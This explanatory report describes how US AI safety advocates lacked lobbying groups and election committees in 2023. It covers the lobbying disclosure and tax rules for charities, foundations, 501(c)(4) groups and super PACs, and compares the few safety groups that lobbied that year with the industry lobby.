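# Why AI safety advocates had little lobbying and campaign machinery in 2023, and what was built afterwards

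## What is political machinery, and why does its absence in 2023 matter?

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for public policy against catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. In 2023 their warnings reached the United States Congress and the White House within a few months. By a common account, they had little political machinery at the time: few lobbyists, almost no organisations free to lobby without limit, and no campaign committee of note. Since then the AI industry and the advocates have both built lobbying groups and election committees, and the two sides opposed each other in the 2026 elections. People close to the events still disagree about whether earlier machinery would have changed anything.

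The Center for AI Safety stated the advocates' concern in one sentence in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Groups concerned mainly with bias, privacy, jobs or copyright also want AI laws, and some of them also use the label "AI safety". According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay critical of the movement, the people who feared extinction used the name first, and factions with smaller worries then took it over. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement, but each ran a company that an AI law would bind,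 so their companies' lobbyists belong on the industry's side of any comparison.

### What an organised interest has in Washington

A company, union or trade association with business before Congress normally has lobbyists, an organisation that is free to lobby, a committee that spends money on elections, and people whom candidates and their staff already know.

Federal disclosure law defines lobbying much more narrowly than everyday speech, which uses the word for any attempt to influence an official. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (U.S. Code, *§ 1601. Findings*, and the sections that follow) bases its definition on the "lobbying contact", a spoken or written message to a covered official on a client's behalf about matters such as a bill, a regulation, an executive order, a federal contract or a nomination that needs Senate approval. Covered officials include members of Congress and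 their staff, the president, and senior people in the executive branch. A lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for work that includes more than one such contact, and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. Research counts towards the 20 percent if the person does it for use in a contact.

Lobbyists, or the organisations that employ them, must register with Congress within 45 days. Small operations are exempt. The statute sets the threshold at $2,500 a quarter in a lobbying firm's income from one client, or $10,000 a quarter in an organisation's own lobbying expenses, and both figures rise with inflation. Registered firms and organisations report their clients, issues and total spending every quarter, but they don't have to break down the spending by issue.

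Under the statute, lobbying contacts do not include testimony to a congressional committee, speeches, published articles, or written answers to officials who have asked for specific information. So the register is a poor guide to whom officials listen to, though a fair one to who pays for repeated private contact with them. Tax law defines lobbying separately, as attempts to influence legislation, either by speaking to legislators (direct lobbying) or by urging the public to do so (grassroots lobbying). A charity's employee who presses the White House about an executive order may therefore be lobbying under the disclosure statute but not under tax law.

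The tax code also determines which organisations can do much of this work. Most research institutes and charities are 501(c)(3) organisations. Their donors can deduct gifts, but the organisations may lobby only to a limited extent and may not campaign at all, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). A 501(c)(4) organisation, the usual form for an advocacy group, may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as that is not its primary activity. Lobbying can be its only activity, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. Its donors get no deduction, but it generally need not name them in public. Unions and trade associations have the same freedom to lobby and campaign under neighbouring sections of the code, so an established industry usually has a suitable organisation before any particular issue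 comes up, while advocates for a new cause have to found one.

Groups raise and spend election money through political action committees, or PACs. A group that raises or spends more than $1,000 a year to influence federal elections generally has to register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign money. A traditional PAC can give money directly to candidates, within legal limits, according to the FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs*. Companies and unions may run their own PACs, but the FEC explains that these can ask only a limited group of people for contributions. A super PAC can take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but can't give to candidates. It pays for independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* describes as spending that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identified candidate,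 without any cooperation with a campaign or party. A hybrid PAC keeps one bank account for gifts to candidates and another for independent spending.

Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections, and further litigation and FEC decisions allowed committees to pool such money. Super PACs must report their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the filing may name the organisation but not the people who funded it.

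An interest group's ties to the people who hold or seek office are informal, and money alone does not build them quickly. A legislative aide who must assess a bill by tomorrow will call someone she already trusts. Bradley Tusk's opinion piece for The Hill, *A campaign plan to put AI regulation in the political zeitgeist* (2023), describes how a new cause might build such ties. Tusk is a political strategist who once managed a campaign for Michael Bloomberg. Under his plan, the Center for AI Safety or another group would form a PAC and write a short policy agenda that candidates for any office could sign. It would turn the agenda into a questionnaire, so that each campaign had to work out a position on AI, and then endorse candidates or urge voters to reject them based on their answers. It would draft bills and find lead sponsors during the campaign. After the election, it would demand that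 everyone who had signed the agenda co-sponsor the bill, and publicly shame those who broke their word. The plan relies largely on the order of these steps. By the time the bill arrives, its supporters have already promised to back it and know who will complain if they do not.

### The attention of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called it the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).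 The sentence on extinction followed on 30 May. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, some of which involved outside oversight of their systems (Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). On 13 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and his colleagues opened the AI Insight Forums, nine closed sessions with 165 guests that ended on 6 December (Lazzaro, *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, 2023). On 30 October the Biden administration issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which among other things told the Commerce Department to write guidelines and standards for AI safety and security (Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*).

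Senator Josh Hawley said at the May hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". This sudden attention partly excuses the advocates. Campaign work of the sort Tusk had in mind also follows the election calendar, and the last congressional election was in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Much of the Senate's attention to AI also went to issues other than catastrophe. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal said that the displacement of millions of workers was perhaps his biggest nightmare. Of the nine Senate forums, one dealt with what Lazzaro calls "doomsday scenarios"; the others covered subjects such as elections, copyright, privacy and the workforce. Advocates who wanted laws on extreme risks had to compete for the same senators' time with everyone who wanted laws on other issues, many of whom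 already had lobbyists. Public Citizen counted 566 organisations that lobbied on AI and closely related issues in 2023, up from 272 in 2022.

Congress passed no comprehensive AI statute in 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the company commitments as a bridge to government action. An executive order binds federal agencies only until a later president withdraws it. At the last forum, in December, Schumer still spoke of comprehensive legislation as something Congress had yet to draft, and called the task "exceedingly ambitious".

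### The claim, and the dispute over it

The claim about 2023 is both that AI safety advocates lacked political machinery when attention was at its height and that they could have achieved more with it. They might have won a law, a tougher executive order, or better protection for the gains they did make.

Tusk made a version of this argument within days of the extinction statement. He thought a letter on its own would achieve little, because politicians seldom act on a problem they know about unless acting is in their clear political interest. Governments had known about climate change for decades before they took meaningful steps. The Center for AI Safety's press release cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, which gives some support to the idea that advocates had public worry to draw on. Tusk thought they lacked any means of making a candidate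 pay attention to that worry.

Later writers within the movement reached the same view. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a group that pressed Congress for AI safety law, argues in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that policy ideas have almost no chance against opposition and inertia unless dedicated advocates push them. He writes from first-hand experience, but his series opens with an appeal for donations to his own organisation. A 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, estimates that US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also from 2026, focuses more on breadth, arguing that a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a coalition that could turn ordinary people's anxiety into political action. All three pieces argue for more advocacy now, but they are weaker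 evidence of what more advocacy would have achieved in 2023.

Critics dispute both parts. One contributor to the discussion of *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether advocates were unprepared at all, pointing to well-funded organisations that could recruit credible signatories, sympathetic coverage in nearly every mainstream Western newspaper, a responsive public, and millions of dollars from the British government for safety work. Advocates also had access to lawmakers. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, lists as speakers the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.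 These are real assets, but none of them is a lobbyist or a PAC, and part of the dispute is over what a movement needs to count as prepared.

The claim that this absence did harm is harder to settle, because it concerns events that did not happen. One reason to doubt it is that Congress is slow to legislate. Senator Richard Durbin told the May hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down", and Blumenthal admitted that Congress had already failed to meet the moment on social media. Tusk himself notes in his article that the country still had no national law on consumer data privacy, and that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what users post, was still in force even though Presidents Biden and Trump had each called for its repeal or reform. Given that record, his assurance that an AI campaign "shouldn't be that hard" looks optimistic.

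Another reason is that machinery may have mattered least in 2023. Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that policymakers now have much less demand for clever experts with uncontroversial information about a new technology, and that advising on AI has become more like other political advocacy, which requires alliances and political capital. If he is right, advocates could rely more on expertise in 2023 than they can now, and a lobbying operation would have added less then than it would today. But such an operation takes time to build, so a group that waited until expertise was no longer enough would have started late.

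Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, written after a prominent AI safety bill had failed in California, instead attributes the disappointments to a policy window that was too small for people's ambitions. If so, better lobbying would have run into the same limits. But the article also faults safety advocates for failing to protect the Biden executive order from hostile politics. That loss would be separate from the lack of a statute, and it came after 2023. Allies in both parties, and a lobbying group to keep them, might have reduced it.

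## What did US law let charities and foundations spend on politics?

Research institutes and foundations did much of the early work on AI risk, and both are generally 501(c)(3) organisations. The amount of lobbying US law allows them depends on whether they are public charities or private foundations.

A public charity gets its money from many sources, while a private foundation gets it from a few, usually one donor or family. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law presumes an organisation is a foundation unless it applies for public charity status and qualifies. Foundations face stricter rules on politics, so an activity can be lawful for a research institute but taxable for the foundation that funds it.

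### How much a public charity may lobby

In 1934 Congress set the basic limit on lobbying by charities, requiring that "no substantial part" of a charity's activities consist of attempts to influence legislation. The record of the debate is thin, but the Congressional Research Service infers that Congress was worried about organisations that lobbied while collecting deductible gifts. Congress did not define "substantial", so the IRS weighs all the circumstances, including how much money a charity spends on lobbying and how much time its staff and volunteers give to it. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021), a guide for charities that want to lobby, cites a 1950s federal court decision that referred to 5 percent of an organisation's "time and effort". Charities can use that figure as a rough benchmark, but staying below it does not guarantee that they comply.

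A charity that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its exemption and owe tax on all its income. It then also owes a tax of 5 percent of what it spent on lobbying that year. Managers who approved the spending knowing that the charity would likely lose its exemption may owe another 5 percent.

In 1976 Congress gave public charities other than churches a more predictable option. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, they can choose to have their lobbying judged by spending alone. A charity can file the form for this at any point in the tax year, and the choice stands until the charity revokes it, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The allowance depends on the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures", meaning what it spends on its mission, including administration and lobbying but excluding any separate fundraising unit. The U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code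 § 4911* sets the allowance in bands.

| Yearly spending on the charity's mission | Share it may spend on lobbying | Total allowance at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $175,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $225,000 |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5% | $1 million, the ceiling |

A charity that spends $5 million a year may put up to $400,000 of that toward lobbying. The first three bands contribute $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000, and 5 percent of the remaining $3.5 million adds $175,000. At most a quarter of the allowance, or $100,000, may go to grassroots lobbying, but the charity could spend all $400,000 on direct contact with legislators and their staff.

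A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling on lobbying when it spends $17 million a year, and growing further does not raise its limit. The first $1.5 million of spending allows $225,000 of lobbying, and the remaining $775,000 requires another $15.5 million of spending at the 5 percent rate. Small charities may therefore spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. A charity that spends $500,000 a year may put 20 percent of it into lobbying, compared with 8 percent for one that spends $5 million and 2 percent for one that spends $50 million.

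Ten independent charities of $5 million each could spend $4 million on lobbying between them, four times the limit for a single $50 million charity. A large charity can't get round this by splitting itself up, because the code generally treats two organisations as one if one can bind the other's decisions on legislation, or controls enough votes on its board to do so. Congress has not changed the dollar amounts since 1976, and Political Law Briefing (2026) still gives the same $1 million ceiling, so inflation has tightened the limit on large charities.

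Overspending under 501(h) is much less dangerous than under the older test. If the $5 million charity spent $500,000 on direct lobbying in one year, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the $100,000 above its allowance, or $25,000. It would lose its exemption only if it "normally" spent more than 150 percent of its allowance, which the IRS judges over a four-year period. If the charity stayed the same size, that would mean averaging more than $600,000 a year on all lobbying, or more than $150,000 on grassroots lobbying. The limits apply only to spending, so volunteers' time does not use up the allowance.

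Jill Manny's article *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (2012), which the Congressional Research Service cites, found that under 2 percent of eligible charities had made the election. Many of the others presumably never lobby, so the figure is weak evidence of caution. But any charity that did lobby without making the election was subject to a vague limit instead of a clear one.

The $5 million charity's allowance comes to $100,000 a quarter, several times the level of spending that requires an organisation to register under the disclosure statute. A charity of that size could have kept registered lobbyists in Washington throughout 2023 without giving up its tax status.

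### Advice that does not count as lobbying

Several of the most useful ways to influence AI policy in 2023 did not count as lobbying under the tax code. According to the IRS's *INFO 2004-0169* (2004), a letter answering a charity's questions about foundations, lobbying does not include contact with executive officials about regulations and other policies that involve no legislation. A charity or a foundation could therefore press the White House over the voluntary commitments of July 2023, or the executive order of October, as often as it liked. Such contact counts as lobbying when its main purpose is to influence a bill that the official may help to shape.

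"Nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" has its own exception from the lobbying rules. It may take a side if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own view. The Treasury's rules for foundations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.4945–2 Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), illustrate this with examples about pesticides. In one, an organisation publishes a study that finds a pesticide extremely harmful, calls a pending Senate bill to ban it "much needed", and names undecided senators on the committee. The study still qualifies because it also gives the pesticide's advantages, but it becomes lobbying if the organisation adds a sentence telling readers to write to those senators. A "fact sheet" that leaves out contrary experiments does not qualify.

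By the same reasoning, a think tank could publish a balanced report in favour of a licensing bill for AI, and give copies to congressional offices, without using any of its lobbying allowance. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, an organisation that writes a report mainly for a lobbying campaign, and mails it out with a request to contact legislators, has to count the cost of both the report and the mailing as lobbying. If it first distributes the report widely without that request, it has to count only the cost of the mailing.

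Testimony at a legislature's request generally doesn't count against a charity's lobbying allowance either, and neither does technical advice to a committee, but the exception for advice is narrow. The committee must ask in writing and in its own name, and the answer must be open to all its members. A letter from one senator does not qualify, and neither does a phone call from a senator's aide, though an aide with a draft bill and a deadline is likely to phone. The charity can still give the aide its opinion of the bill, but it must charge the cost to its allowance unless the answer is balanced enough to qualify as research.

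Discussing a problem in general terms, without addressing a specific bill, usually doesn't count as lobbying either. This is less certain for charities that have stayed under the 1934 test, where a public appeal about broad policy positions can count as lobbying even if it names no legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### What a private foundation may pay for

A private foundation can't use the 501(h) scale. It owes a 20 percent tax on every dollar it spends on its own lobbying, however small a part of its work that is, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying by private foundations*. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can themselves owe 5 percent, up to $10,000 per expenditure, according to the text of the law reproduced by Missouri Southern State University. If the foundation doesn't try to get the money back, the IRS may add a tax of 100 percent. A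 foundation that paid a lobbying firm $100,000 and didn't try to recover it could therefore owe another $120,000 in tax. Hardly any board would accept that, so in practice the tax works as a ban.

Foundations have far more freedom when they give to public charities that lobby. A foundation owes no tax on a general support grant as long as it has not earmarked the money for lobbying. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it tries to change state mental health laws. The foundation makes an unrestricted grant and owes no tax, even though the charity later spends the money on that campaign. Earmarking requires an oral or written agreement that the grant will pay for lobbying. In its 2004 letter, the IRS added that a line in the contract denying any such agreement is enough to show that the grant is not earmarked, unless there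 is evidence otherwise. It also said that a foundation giving to a public charity need not forbid lobbying. The letter is general information, not a binding ruling, but it follows the regulation on earmarking closely.

Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation owes no tax on a grant for a particular project if it does not earmark the money for lobbying and gives no more than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a charity plans a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying, a foundation may give up to $180,000 without owing tax. If it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000. It may rely on the charity's signed budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures, and the IRS letter adds that it need not ask who else is funding the project. Two foundations could therefore give $100,000 each and fund the whole project, including the lobbying, without either owing tax.

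The protection weakens once a foundation learns that a budget was wrong. In another example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a foundation pays $40,000 a year towards a charity's project with a yearly budget of $100,000, half of it for lobbying. The charity spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. The first payment stays tax-free, because the foundation had no reason to distrust the budget. If the foundation makes the second payment knowing this, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of that payment is taxable.

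According to Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023), many funders avoid these calculations by prohibiting any use of the money for lobbying, because they fear that a project grant might look earmarked. The law does not require this prohibition for grants to public charities. Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying overview for private foundations*, a law firm's summary, notes that a foundation can instead state that it has not earmarked the grant, which leaves the charity free to lobby with it. But if the funder chooses to put a prohibition in the grant contract, the charity that signs it is legally bound by it.

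A 501(c)(4) advocacy group is not a public charity, so a foundation that gives it a grant must follow a monitoring procedure that the tax code calls "expenditure responsibility". Adler & Colvin note that the grant contract must expressly prohibit lobbying. The foundation can pay for the group's research, but not for its meetings with congressional staff about a bill.

So a foundation worried about AI in 2023 could not commission a lobbying campaign. But it could give general support to a public charity that it expected to run one, and let the charity decide how to use the money.

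### Elections

The law leaves charities and foundations much less room in elections. A 501(c)(3) organisation may not give money to a campaign or make a statement on its own behalf for or against a candidate, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. There is no exception for small amounts. The rule goes back to a floor amendment that Senator Lyndon Johnson introduced in 1954, with almost no recorded discussion. Congress made it a condition of tax exemption, which the IRS's *Frequently asked questions about the ban on political campaign intervention* calls a "privilege". Charities may still publish voter guides, hold candidate forums and encourage people to vote, but only if none of this favours one candidate over another.

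A charity therefore could not have run most of the AI campaign that Bradley Tusk proposed in 2023. It might have been able to send every candidate the same questionnaire and publish the answers evenhandedly. But endorsing the candidates who gave good answers, or telling voters to reject the others, would have put its tax exemption at risk.

A 501(c)(4) group could have both lobbied and campaigned, as long as campaigning was not its primary activity. It would have owed tax on certain political spending. It could generally have kept its donors' names private, which the AI industry and its critics later argued over.

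The most important change for donors who wanted to spend heavily on elections came from a 2010 court case. The founders of SpeechNow.org, a non-profit association, wanted to pool individuals' money for messages urging the election or defeat of federal candidates. Federal law capped each person's gift to such a committee at $5,000. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the commission had only two of the four members it needed to give an official opinion on the plan, and SpeechNow sued in February 2008. The district court refused to suspend the cap. It pointed to the close ties between nominally independent groups and the parties in the 2004 elections, and found such groups well placed to sell access to politicians.

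In January 2010, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* that the government has no anti-corruption interest in limiting independent expenditures. The appeals court applied that ruling to SpeechNow on 26 March. It reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt a politician, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently, so the $5,000 cap on those gifts was unjustified. The court upheld the duty to register and disclose donors and left the limits on gifts to candidates unchanged. These committees are now called super PACs, according to Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. Anyone with the money could have funded one focused on AI at any time in the 13 years before 2023.

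### What the law forbade and what it made costlier

Only some of these rules effectively barred an activity. Charities and foundations could not take part in election campaigns, charities could not make lobbying a substantial part of their work, and foundations could not pay for lobbying without a prohibitive tax. Anyone could still do these things by setting up a 501(c)(4) group or a super PAC and funding it with other money, though the law made that more expensive.

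Suppose a donor in the 37 percent tax bracket can deduct a charitable gift in full. Giving $1 million to a charity costs her $630,000 after tax. Giving the same amount to a 501(c)(4) group or a super PAC costs her the full $1 million, about 59 percent more, because she can't deduct it. This difference is a good reason to fund research if she thinks a dollar does about as much good there as in lobbying, but lobbying is still the better use of her money if she thinks it does twice as much good per dollar.

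Money that a donor has already put into a foundation or a donor-advised fund is harder to redirect to politics. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and recommends grants later. One advocate estimates that about 38 percent of US giving is closed to 501(c)(4) groups because foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching programmes often cannot give to them. He does not show how he reached the number, and a national average is a poor guide to a small field that depended on a handful of large donors. "Often cannot" also mixes legal limits with the institutions' own policies. According to the IRS letter, a community foundation that is a public charity may even earmark grants for lobbying if it counts them against its own limit.

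Those donors were free to act as individuals. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in 2023, was backed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Tax and election law allowed them, and any other rich person who feared a catastrophe, to give after-tax money to an advocacy group, pay a lobbying firm, or fund a super PAC without limit, so whether to do so was a matter of judgement and policy.

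The law explains well why the research charities did no campaign work themselves, and why advocates had to found new organisations before they could endorse candidates or lobby without limit. It also restricted advocates more than their opponents. An AI company could lobby with its own revenue, and a trade association had no cap on its lobbying, while a movement that relied on tax-deductible gifts had to raise separate money for the same work, which cost donors more because it wasn't deductible.

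The law does little to explain why there were so few registered lobbyists, since even a mid-sized charity could legally spend a substantial amount on them. Nor does it explain dealings with the White House over executive policy, where the lobbying limits did not apply. The law may have had a larger indirect effect, because vague standards made boards nervous and contracts ruled out lobbying as a precaution, but organizations can largely resolve such concerns by consulting a lawyer and filing a form.

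Charities report their lobbying to the IRS on Schedule C of their annual return, which is public. If the legal limit held AI safety charities back in 2023, their returns for that year should show lobbying spending close to it.

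## Which lobbying groups did AI safety advocates have in 2023, and how did they compare with industry?

At least one safety group had no legal limit on its lobbying in 2023, but it spent very little that year, mainly because it had only just started. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, began that July as a 501(c)(4) group. By the end of December it had raised $718,870 and spent $139,139, according to the tax return data in Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*. The fund told the IRS that it was still obtaining its tax status, securing money and starting its programmes.

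Six other groups that pressed for AI safety policy, then or soon afterwards, existed or were forming by the end of 2023.

| Group | Began | Kind of organisation | Federal lobbying registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Charity | Before 2023 |
| Encode Justice | 2020 | Youth advocacy group | None known for 2023 |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | Social welfare non-profit | From 14 July 2023 |
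| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | July 2023 | 501(c)(4) group | From 11 September 2023 |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Protest group | None known for 2023 |
| AI Policy Institute | August 2023 | Polling and policy group | Planned, but not begun by October |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | Advocacy group, still forming in October | None known for 2023 |

The last column shows the date each registration took effect. The form may have reached Congress weeks or months later.

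### The three groups with lobbyists

The Action Fund had two employees. Its director, Varun Krovi, worked full time and earned $80,208 for the part of the year he worked there. Dan Hendrycks, who also ran the Center for AI Safety, served as unpaid president for about five hours a week. Pay and related costs made up about three quarters of the fund's spending. It hired no outside lobbying firm, bought no advertising and spent $894 on travel. Its total spending of $139,139 also covered legal fees and administration, so that figure is an upper limit on the fund's lobbying spending that year.

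The IRS letter on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's tax status dates from September 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. The fund's lobbying registration took effect the same month. On 20 October, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that the Center for AI Safety had recently registered its first federal lobbyist. The IRS did not receive the fund's tax return until 15 November 2024, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. Anyone judging the size of the safety lobby in 2023 would therefore have known that the fund had a lobbyist but not how small its budget was.

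The Center for AI Policy was the most explicit of the three about catastrophe. It registered as a non-profit with a "social welfare purpose", the tax code's term for a 501(c)(4) group. Two of its people, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, first appear as lobbyists in their own names, with the centre as their client, from 14 July and 1 August 2023 respectively. The centre's own registration took effect on 20 November. Kraus registered to support legislation "that mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*. The only bill listed for him is Senator Brian Schatz's AI Labeling Act, which dealt with disclosing the use of AI, not extreme risks. This suggests that lobbyists had few bills on extreme risks to support at the time.

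The centre reported $483,720 of lobbying in nine disclosures between December 2023 and early 2025, all of it by its own staff, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Only the last six weeks of 2023 fall under the centre's own registration, so nearly all of that money must belong to later years. The figure is also rough, because Legis1 attributes disclosures worth $531,720 to one of the centre's lobbyists, more than the centre's total.

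The Future of Life Institute already had some experience of paying people to lobby Congress when it published its open letter in March 2023. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*, it registered lobbyists on a series of federal bills from 2020 to 2022, including yearly spending bills and the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act, a large package of subsidies for semiconductors and research. A separate ProPublica record lists four lobbyists who worked for the institute at some point. One had been a staff assistant to two senators, and another a special assistant to the secretary of transportation.

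The Future of Life Institute is a charity, so the tax code limited its lobbying, but the limit was generous. Its financial statement for 2023 shows $9.9 million in grants to other charities, $5.4 million spent on its own programmes and $1 million on management. If all of that counted as spending on its mission, and if the institute had chosen the 501(h) scale, it could have spent about $965,000 on lobbying that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and one other AI company together reported spending less than that on lobbying. The institute was not short of money either, having made $372.7 million in grants the year before.

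### The groups without lobbyists

Daniel Colson, a serial entrepreneur, launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. By October, Axios, Vox and other outlets had featured its polls and research, and the institute told Matsakis that it had met two dozen lawmakers and would soon expand into formal lobbying. The meetings did not necessarily break the disclosure rules, since a new group's founder may well spend less than a fifth of his time on lobbying.

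Americans for Responsible Innovation was at an earlier stage. Eric Gastfriend, who ran an addiction-treatment telehealth company with his father, was paying for it himself. According to Matsakis, the group said in a job listing that it would "become one of the major players influencing AI policy". It had not done so by October 2023, so it belongs with what advocates built later.

Encode Justice and PauseAI worked mainly through members and volunteers. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice as a teenager to campaign on algorithms in the justice system, and it later took up AI risk more broadly. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands, held protests to demand a halt to training the most powerful systems. TIME's article on AI lobbying in 2023 names only the Center for AI Policy and the Action Fund as safety groups that filed for the first time that year. It names them as examples, so the omission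 of Encode Justice and PauseAI is only weak evidence that they did not file.

Small groups can also stay below the disclosure thresholds, which have risen with inflation to about $3,000 a quarter for a lobbying firm's client and $13,000 for an organisation with its own lobbyists, according to ProPublica. A group could therefore spend about $50,000 a year on its own part-time lobbyist without registering. Some safety lobbying in 2023 probably went unreported for this reason, but not very much, because the thresholds are low.

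### The call for an election committee

None of the seven groups is known to have had a PAC in 2023. In an article for The Hill, Bradley Tusk urged the Center for AI Safety "or some other group" to create one. He wrote that the extinction statement of 30 May had come out "this week", so the article dates from that day or the next few days.

Tusk was thinking of the 2024 elections, when the presidency, every House seat and a third of the Senate would be up for a vote. He wanted the campaign to begin with polls showing public fear of AI, then press debate moderators to ask about it and fill candidates' town halls with people ready to do the same. He expected a simple, non-partisan bill to pass in cities and states, and "maybe even make some inroads in D.C."

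The Center for AI Safety, as a charity, could not have followed this advice, but the Action Fund, founded within about two months of Tusk's article, could have. The programmes it reported to the IRS for 2023 were advocacy and lobbying, policy research, and events such as workshops. Matsakis, writing about the new groups in October, reported research, polling and plans to lobby, but no plans to spend on elections. Neither source is a search of the FEC's records, so a tiny committee might have gone unnoticed. But a committee that spent serious money would have had to register and name its donors, and journalists were already looking for that kind of connection.

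### How many organisations lobbied on AI

The most widely quoted count comes from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics. It shows that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023 (Henshall, 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*). ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives a later OpenSecrets count of 460 for 2023. Late or corrected filings would explain the small difference.

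Public Citizen's total of 566 is higher mainly because it used broader search terms. Its researchers collected every disclosure that contained "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" or "facial recognition", and then removed false matches. This count would include a carmaker that lobbied on self-driving vehicles without mentioning AI, but a count limited to AI by name would not. The gap between the two counts was 114 organisations in 2022 and 115 in 2023. This fits with a steady group of clients who had lobbied on driverless cars and face recognition for years, and whose number did not grow when ChatGPT arrived. The steady gap also explains why growth looks slower in Public Citizen's figures, at 108 percent against 185 percent in the original OpenSecrets count.

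Most of the newcomers arrived after the first quarter. Nearly 140 filers mentioned AI in their disclosures for January to March 2023, according to Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray*. A single quarter will always show fewer names than a full year, but Public Citizen's quarterly figures also show an increase, from 323 lobbyists who reported lobbying the White House on AI-related issues in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth, when President Biden signed his executive order.

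More than 330 of the organisations that OpenSecrets counted as lobbying on AI in 2023 had not done so the year before, so by that measure most of the business lobby was as new to the subject as the safety groups were. But a bank or hospital chain that took up AI in 2023 usually had lobbyists in Washington already, and only had to ask them to cover AI too. The Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy had to raise money, hire staff and register before they could begin.

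Public Citizen's best-known figure, "more than 3,400 lobbyists", counts pairs of clients and lobbyists, so someone hired by both Apple and Oracle would count twice. There were 3,410 pairs but 2,136 individual lobbyists. Each lobbyist also counts in full, however little of their work concerned AI. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 64 lobbyists in the data, more than Microsoft's 60, and it seems unlikely that most of Intuit's lobbyists spent much of the year on AI.

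In 85 percent of the pairs, Public Citizen classed the lobbyist as working for a company or a group aligned with companies. The Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business association, had the most lobbyists, with 81. Public Citizen judged that only five of the 50 clients with the most lobbyists did not represent corporate interests: two hospitals, the trade union federation AFL-CIO, AARP (which represents older Americans), and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate power, and other researchers might define "corporate interests" differently, but no reasonable definition would change the results much. No AI safety group was close to the top 50.

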